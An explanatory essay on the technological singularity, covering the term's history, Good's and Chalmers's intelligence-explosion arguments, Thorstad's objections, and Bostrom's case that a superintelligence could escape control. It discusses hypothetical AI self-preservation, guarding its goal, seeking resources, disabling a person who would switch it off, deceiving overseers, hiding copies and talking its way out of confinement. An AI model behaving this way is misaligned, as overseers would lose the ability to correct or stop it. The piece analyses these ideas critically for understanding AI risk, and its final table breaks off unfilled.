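# The technological singularity as feared by Bill Gates and Elon Musk: what the idea means and why it is considered a risk

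## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological growth is irreversible and beyond human control or prediction. In most versions, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it by becoming good enough at research to build better machines, so that people no longer determine how fast technology advances. Mathematicians were discussing something like it in the 1950s, science-fiction writers took it up in the 1980s, and heads of AI companies now use the word in interviews.

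Bill Gates and Elon Musk are among the best-known people to voice fear of where this leads. Gates co-founded Microsoft and made his fortune from its shares. The company has become one of the largest investors in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found OpenAI in 2015, and now competes with it through the company that makes the Grok models.

Gates has mostly spoken of "super intelligence", while Musk claimed in 2026 that the singularity has already begun. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Both terms describe only how capable a machine is, while "singularity" also concerns how fast it arrived and whether anyone can still switch it off.

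### How the word reached technology

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a rule that works everywhere nearby stops working. For example, 1/x equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. A singularity can also occur where nothing becomes infinite. The absolute value of x, whose graph is a V with its tip at zero, has an ordinary value at the tip, but its slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, so the slope at the tip is undefined.

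Physicists use the word "singularity" for a breakdown in spacetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a black hole is a region from which nothing, not even light, can escape, and a typical one has a singularity at its center, where the path of a falling particle ends after a finite time. Many physicists take this as a sign that general relativity, the theory that predicts it, breaks down there; others think the singularity may be a real feature of the world. Writers on technology have borrowed two images from the black hole, a center where the theory fails and an edge past which no outsider can see.

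The earliest known use of "singularity" for human history comes from an obituary. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam gave the conversation only one sentence, with no date and no quotation marks. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, now in an archive file labeled *Ulam Obituary*, he described his first draft as "written in haste". So it is hard to be sure which of the two men chose the word, or how much he meant by it. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. If either man had that sense in mind, the phrase suggests a future that no trend line can capture,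 rather than a curve shooting upward.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, applied the word to machines. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase on a panel in 1982. He thought that once a machine matched human intelligence, the creative drive would no longer come from people, and what followed would be in some sense unknowable. In a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that the transition would be "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem for novelists. He wrote that an author could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war happened in between.

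The full statement came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he saw four ways to get there:

1. Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
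3. The link between person and computer grows so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge thought that enhancing people might well be easier than building AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He also distinguished his view from von Neumann's, which he read as still describing normal progress. Vinge believed that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

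Vinge also said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a colleague had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it "within thirty years" for thirty years. His forecast rested mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he acknowledged was a shaky basis. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought machines were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw computing power, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the machines of the day might be short by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never come. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) called it "not at all a sure thing".

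Most readers know the version that Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, set out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that progress compounds because each generation of technology helps to build the next. Any single technology levels off, but he argued that overall progress continues because a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. He also expected brain scans to show engineers how to organize the computation. From this he predicted that machines would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

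Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In his account, implants do more and more of a person's thinking until most of it is no longer biological, and no separate machine race ever overtakes humanity.

Critics dispute both halves of the forecast. Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that real growth tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and then flattens. Early data fit either curve, so a forecaster cannot use them to tell which one growth will follow. The neuroscientist David Linden accepts that data about the brain may be growing exponentially but thinks that understanding of the brain grows far more slowly. His objection seems more damaging to the 2045 date, because even with cheap computing, nobody can build a mind without knowing what to compute.

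### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term and finds three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One of the nine is literally infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg notes few people, if any, find plausible. The objection that nothing physical can be infinite therefore doesn't refute what most people mean by the singularity. They use the mathematical word as a metaphor, and each of the three claims needs its own support.

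Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, had separated the same three in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gave each a modest and a strong form.

The modest form of the accelerating change thesis claims that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. Kurzweil's forecasts depend on the strong form. Neither form requires a mind smarter than a human one, since human engineers with ever better tools could keep progress accelerating. An exponential curve also has no singularity in the mathematical sense, since no date on it is special and its value is finite at every date.

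The prediction horizon is Vinge's idea. Humans have made every invention so far, and once something smarter does the inventing, people can no longer predict what happens next. Sandberg describes a simple model in which this happens without acceleration. Human ability stays constant, and machine ability is *a* + *bt*, which rises by the same amount every year. Machine ability starts far below the human level, crosses the rather narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one, and keeps rising. The crossing would probably surprise people, since they notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

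If the future after superintelligence were absolutely unpredictable, as the strong form of this claim holds, nobody would have grounds to fear it or look forward to it. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot guess any of its moves can still confidently predict that he will lose, so it is possible to know something about an outcome without knowing how it will come about.

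An intelligence explosion is a runaway rise in machine ability that happens when AI systems help build more capable successors, which do the same at a growing pace. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. An explosion does not depend on a long history of acceleration, because it could begin after decades of slow progress. It could also reach a physical limit and stop at a level whose broad consequences people had foreseen.

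Yudkowsky observed that the modest forms support one another while the strong forms conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong horizon claim, which rules out such forecasts. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because machines that redesign themselves would depart from the old trend. The distinction matters when weighing a public warning about "the singularity", because evidence that chips keep getting faster bears on acceleration but does very little by itself to show that an explosion is coming.

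Partly for this reason, specialists now use the word less. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, people have used it inconsistently and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. They tend to talk instead about an intelligence explosion, or about "takeoff", meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be fast or slow.

### Where the danger lies

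The common definition of the singularity combines very fast growth, irreversibility and the loss of human control. These do not have to occur together, and some are much more alarming than others.

Neither fast growth nor irreversible change is harmful in itself, though irreversibility makes mistakes more serious. A decade that brought a century's worth of new medicines would be good for most people. Vinge's comparisons in 2005 included fire, agriculture and the printing press. Nobody could have reversed any of them once they had spread, and few people would want to.

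Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that affect them. Even if they notice that a change is going badly, they cannot slow it down or alter its course. Speed and irreversibility matter mainly because they weaken control. Speed leaves people less time to correct a mistake, and irreversibility prevents a second attempt. Vinge likewise found many reasons to be hopeful about a "soft" takeoff that lasted years, but very few about a "hard" one that might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning.

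He doubted that people could keep control by locking the machine up. In 1993 he compared the machine to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He thought building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build the unrestricted kind. Both arguments are suggestive, but the first assumes that a machine would want to get out as a person would, and that assumption needs its own argument.

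If people lost control of AI systems, what happened next would depend on what those systems were trying to do. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Vinge could picture a universe "filled with benevolent gods" as well as human extinction, and he did not consider extinction the most frightening possibility.

Many people who expect a singularity welcome it, Kurzweil above all. He grants that machines could get out of hand, but he expects the new intelligence to develop within human society, share its values and eventually become an altered form of humanity. On this view, humans would not lose control to an outside party. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 1994 that people might think of intelligent robots as their children and be content to leave the world to them. So those who hope for a singularity and those who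 dread it disagree partly about whether it will come, but also largely about who or what would be in charge afterwards and whether that should trouble anyone.

Merging may be less safe than it sounds. One of Vinge's early readers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge himself wondered how much sympathy a vastly enlarged mind would keep for the person it had once been. The worry about an elite also raises the danger of misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In these cases the system may be doing exactly what its user intends. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Superintelligence could pose such a risk if nobody could stop it, or if only a few people could control it.

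## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave most of his space to how a brain or a computer might store and recall meaning. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the start. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and his reasoning went roughly like this:

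1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than people are.
3. If people designed the first one, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The proviso makes the benefits depend on the machine's cooperation, and Good was proposing to learn from the machine itself how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso, which makes it sound like a promise.

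Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. Vinge later complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint seems fair to the 1965 paper but a little harsh on Good himself, since Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already named utopia and extermination as possible outcomes and had said that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

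Good dealt with two objections. The first came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The second came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good thought this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he considered it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

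Good explained why he expected the last stretch to add little cost in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he noted, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that the hard part was probably building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's level would cost many times more, but going from there to "the baby Newton" would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

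Good guessed in 1962 that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed, but his argument is only about what would follow if someone built such a machine. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought this unlikely.

The weak point in Good's argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from building an ultraintelligent machine. His definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any person. It doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build, and whether improvement is explosive or slow depends on both.

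### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic would have to say which part was wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what people now call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

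1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers attaches the qualification "absent defeaters" to each premise and to the conclusion that AI++ will arrive before too long. His time limits are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

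A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban, or a general loss of interest would count. Chalmers deliberately did not define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because the conclusion would then be nearly empty. Under his definition, machines running out of ways to improve is not a defeater, so a critic who expects that to happen is disputing a premise.

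Chalmers offered two arguments for premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Someone who thinks the brain does something no machine can copy will reject the first argument. Chalmers thought there was little evidence for that view, but he didn't regard the matter as closed. Doubts about whether a machine could be conscious don't affect either argument, because he measured intelligence entirely by behavior.

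Whether premise 2 holds depends on how people build human-level AI. Having children reliably makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because a more accurate simulation is just a more faithful copy of the same mind. With machine learning, however, the makers of a human-level system can improve the algorithm or extend the training, and it would be an odd coincidence if both stopped working exactly at that level.

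Chalmers's argument depends most on premise 3, which restates Good's argument as a chain in which each system creates a significantly more intelligent one. Its crucial assumption, he said, is a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

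Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, the pioneer of computing, with an average person. He argues that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available and diminishing returns were least likely to show. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. Thorstad's argument is more convincing, though Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case.

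As a fallback, Chalmers argues that the thesis needs to hold only for some type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence meant 100 times human ability, and each generation improved on the last by 10%, 49 generations would be enough.

Chalmers expected that the most likely obstacle to an explosion would be a lack of motivation. People might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might see that creating successors was against their own interests, as in the science-fiction story Good had dismissed. But one AI+ that badly wanted a more capable successor might be enough to restart the process, if it came before any others that could restrain it. When Chalmers discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they generally agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a foreign power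 would then develop the technology first.

### The loop as a growth model

A simple equation makes the disagreement about premise 3 more exact. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems at AI research, and suppose that they do all of this research themselves. Their ability then grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*A*<sup>1+*k*</sup>

where *c* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *k* is the gain from having more capable researchers minus the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *k* is zero, the two cancel and ability grows like money at compound interest.

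For example, suppose that systems twice as able do twice as much research per month. If the next doubling of ability needs 1.68 times as much research as the last one, it takes 1.68/2, or 0.84, times as long. That is the case *k* = 0.25. If it needs 2.38 times as much research, it takes 1.19 times as long, and *k* = −0.25. In both cases new ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months:

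| *k* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | About 1,000-fold (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 months | 10.1 months | 8.5 months | after 62 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | after 120 months |
| −0.25 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | after 295 months |

With *k* = 0.25, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 75 months. The first ten take 62 months and the next ten take 11. This is called hyperbolic growth, and the model diverges at about month 75, as 1/*x* does at zero. With *k* = 0, growth is exponential and never diverges. With *k* = −0.25, ability still rises forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

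Some well-known versions of the argument assume much stronger feedback. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a "speed explosion" in which machines design the processors they run on. If speed doubles after every two years of the machines' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This is the same equation with *k* = 1. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also presented a model that amounts to *k* = 1. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

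Energy is finite and signals can't travel faster than light, and Chalmers acknowledged that these limits rule out endless improvement. The model must therefore stop describing the world by the divergence date at the latest. Thorstad gives population growth as an example of how badly such a model can fail. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 paper fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth that would have made the population infinite by 2026. That year has come, growth has slowed, and the projection Thorstad cites has the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

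So "explosion" has to mean something finite. In his 1962 essay, Good said that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) used the phrase for a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. Both definitions allow *k* to be zero or negative. If some physical limit stopped all growth at 1,000 times the starting level, the three cases in the table would reach that limit after about five, ten and twenty-five years, so they would differ in how much time people had to react.

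The model is too simple in at least two ways. People would still do part of the research for some time, which would weaken the feedback. Also, *k* need not stay constant. It might be positive while easy improvements remain and turn negative once they run out, which would produce an S-curve.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He points out that a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

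He first argues that sustained growth this fast is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and showing that physics permits it isn't enough. How much evidence is needed depends on the version of the claim. Bostrom thought superintelligence would likely emerge over minutes to months, or at most a few years, which needs a great deal of support. Chalmers's premises assert only a rise to well beyond human ability over a few decades, which needs less.

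**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but only because research effort rose enormously. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen over that period. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help much, because the easy discoveries would still be running out.

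The best reply comes from the growth model, in which falling productivity slows the loop but growth still accelerates if the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's chip figures illustrate this. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold increase in the research needed means that each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If every doubling of chip capacity had also doubled the amount of research done, progress would have sped up dramatically. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity. His objection therefore doesn't settle whether *k* is positive or negative.

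It weakens Bostrom's model more. Bostrom assumed that intelligence becomes easier to improve as it rises, and he cited Moore's law as support, supposing that roughly constant effort had kept computing capacity doubling. But the effort rose substantially, which suggests that improvement was getting harder. This removes the historical case for *k* = 1, though *k* could still have a smaller positive value.

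**Bottlenecks.** A process can't run faster than its slowest necessary part allows. If engineers made nine tenths of a computation instantaneous and left the remaining tenth unchanged, the whole would run only ten times faster. Making better chips also requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad doesn't find it plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

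This seems right, and it is a serious problem for scenarios that last hours or days. It is less of a problem for slower ones, because the maximum speed a bottleneck allows may still be high. If only a hundredth of the work couldn't be sped up, the maximum would be a hundred times the normal pace. Even at ten times the normal pace, AI research would get through a decade's work in a year. The loop could also run for a while on better software, without new factories. Thorstad answers that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, though he doesn't claim to know how much room for improvement is left.

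**Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, according to Thorstad. Packing them more tightly produces more heat than engineers can easily remove, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any other way of improving AI to reach limits eventually.

Chalmers had replied to this kind of objection in advance. He accepted that limits exist but saw little reason to think that human brains are near them, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit. He granted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, but he thought that foreseeable supplies would last for many generations of AI+. This reply works well against the idea that machines must stop near the human level. It doesn't establish how quickly they could approach the real limit, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's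 point about speed.

**Ability grows more slowly than its inputs.** Between 1972 and 2022, the transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of about 33 million. Hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling. If this holds generally, ability can grow exponentially only if its inputs grow faster than exponentially.

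This is probably his most interesting objection, but much depends on the scale used. On the Elo scale for chess players, every additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating the same opponent. Chalmers had already noted that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there will be a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.

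In response, Thorstad challenges defenders of the argument to name a measure on which intelligence has grown exponentially, and to explain why an increase on that measure brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI. The natural measure for the loop is the amount of AI research a system completes in a month, which is what *A* represented in the example above. Researchers have only recently begun trying to measure this, and a chess rating is a poor substitute.

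Together, these objections make the fastest scenarios look unlikely and show that Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable, but they don't rule it out. In a reply that applies to several of them, Chalmers argued that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would produce at least some of the same effects.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Good, Chalmers and Thorstad all write as if intelligence were a quantity that a system could have 10% more of. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many explain this by a general factor called *g*, though some researchers think *g* is a statistical artifact. Even if *g* is real in humans, machines needn't show the same pattern, since a program can play chess better than any person and be unable to do anything else.

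The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he complained that Chalmers had consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, which he considered a serious fault in a philosophy talk. Chalmers does define all three in the published paper, but only by comparison with human intelligence, and Pigliucci's complaint still applies to the assumption that some measure can rank humans and machines together.

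Thorstad suggests one way to define such a measure. In 2019, François Chollet, a deep-learning engineer, proposed treating intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its prior knowledge and amount of practice. Chollet does not support Good's argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

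Chalmers's own solution was to avoid the word "intelligence". He wrote that the argument needs only a specific capacity that people can amplify and that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with still more. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and that programmer can build a better one, programming ability could explode whether or not general intelligence exists. This version avoids Pigliucci's complaint and better fits machines that are very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

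It also raises the question of whether other capacities would grow along with programming ability, since few people would worry about programming ability alone. They care more about the capacity to do science, wage war or take over the world. Most of these capacities don't amplify themselves, so they would grow explosively only if they rose along with one that does. Chalmers suspected that enough of them would, partly because a superb designer that lacks some skill might still build a system that has it, but he called the strength of these links a substantive open question. The answer greatly affects the danger, because a machine that could only write better and better software would be much easier to contain than one that also understood people.

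## Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could escape control

Good's argument, even if it succeeds, only concerns how capable machines would become, not what they would do. Bostrom (2014) took up this second question in *Superintelligence* and argued that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. Musk and Gates both recommended the book. Like other specialists, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" and wrote about an intelligence explosion. He thought the prospect deserved serious study even if its probability was only moderately small.

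The argument has four main steps:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal (orthogonality).
2. Almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from switching it off (instrumental convergence).
3. The first superintelligence might rise so quickly that nobody could oppose it (a decisive strategic advantage).
4. A machine could behave well until it no longer needed people's cooperation (the treacherous turn).

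Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi. The goal sounds harmless because it has nothing to do with people.

### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we can't count on a very intelligent machine to be wise enough to lose interest in a pointless goal, as many people expect. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any amount of this skill can go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi could understand exactly why people find that goal pointless and use that understanding to predict what they will do, without their opinion affecting its goal.

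Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely or that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they wanted.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. He bases part of his case on AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI seeks whatever reward its designer specifies, so its intelligence barely restricts its goal. He also argues that physically possible agents could have almost any goal.

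In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that outdoes people at everything and takes control needs general intelligence, which presumably includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes the goal as given. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

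The objection makes it harder to treat orthogonality as true by definition, but it isn't very reassuring. A machine that reflected on its goals would need some standard for judging them, and if it cared only about pi, it would judge giving up pi to be a mistake. Instrumental intelligence alone might also be enough for it to outmaneuver people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, point out that the supposed link between intelligence and morality fails even among humans, since many intelligent people are immoral.

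### Why the pi machine would want more than pi

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would have reason to pursue them. He listed five, and the pi machine has a use for each:

- **Self-preservation.** It can't calculate any digits after someone switches it off.
- **Keeping its goal.** If its makers gave it a different goal, it would calculate fewer digits.
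- **Greater intelligence.** It could find faster methods of calculation.
- **Better technology.** Better computers would produce more digits from the same energy.
- **Resources.** With more matter and energy, it could build and run more computers.

The machine wouldn't need to value its life as people do. Bostrom thought that a program might put keeping its goal ahead of its own survival, because it could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on.

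A machine that was indifferent to people could still be a danger to them, because they might try to stop it and because they use land, energy and materials that it could turn into computers. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has disputed this step for years. In 2019, when he was at Facebook, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct or urge to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in a public exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables a person who might switch it off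 on the way. The robot's best plan is to press the button, even though nobody gave it an instinct or an emotion.

Simple algebra shows where the two sides differ. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, the person switches the robot off with probability *p*, and disabling the person backfires and ends the errand with probability *q*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 − *q* if it disables the person, so it disables the person whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Russell's button always works, so *q* is zero and even a tiny *p* is enough.

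Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate, meaning that *q* is large. That is surely right for a weak robot, but *q* shrinks as the machine becomes more capable than its opponents, and Bostrom's argument concerns a far more capable machine. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could shield its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

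LeCun's main reply was that designers would include safeguards, just as carmakers include brakes. If harming a person carries a penalty *h*, the robot acts only when *p* is greater than *q* + *h*, and a large enough *h* keeps the person safe. This works for any harm the designers foresee, but Russell and Richard Mallah, another participant, doubted that anyone could foresee every harm. For example, a penalty for injuring people might not cover deceiving them or hiding a copy of the program.

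LeCun also noted that the robot has no further reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of some goals, but a machine told to calculate every digit of pi would never finish. Even a limited goal can cause trouble if the machine tries to be as certain as possible of achieving it. Bostrom's example is a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to recount them, because each check makes it slightly more certain.

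Russell's coffee robot example assumes that the machine has a fixed objective and treats it as complete. He didn't conclude that every AI must be dangerous. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear. The robot's behavior therefore depends on how people specify its task, though it is an open question whether Russell's approach can work for a superintelligence.

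The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He assumed an agent's desires were chosen at random, then used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He found a bias toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that leave more options open later. He found no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list and concluded that the thesis supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

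Gallow's result is a useful correction to the idea that almost every goal leads to seeking power, but the bias toward keeping choices open may still partly support that idea. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of four outcomes, and it can reach three of them only by staying switched on, it has a 75% chance of preferring to stay on. Developers also don't choose goals at random, so the practical question is which goals their training methods produce.

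### How one system could get ahead

A machine with dangerous goals is much less of a threat if people or other machines can stop it. Bostrom therefore also argues that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and shape the future to suit its goals.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom give two reasons why the lead might appear suddenly. One is recursive self-improvement, the loop in Good's argument. The other is a "computing overhang". If the software for human-level AI takes a long time to discover while computers keep getting cheaper, plenty of hardware will be available to run it. People could then run a huge number of copies of the AI almost immediately, and each copy might think much faster than a human.

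The effect of a head start depends on the exponent *k* in the growth model described earlier. If two projects follow the same curve six months apart, then six months in, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival in all three cases.

| *k* | Leader's advantage at month 6 | Advantage when the leader has improved about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
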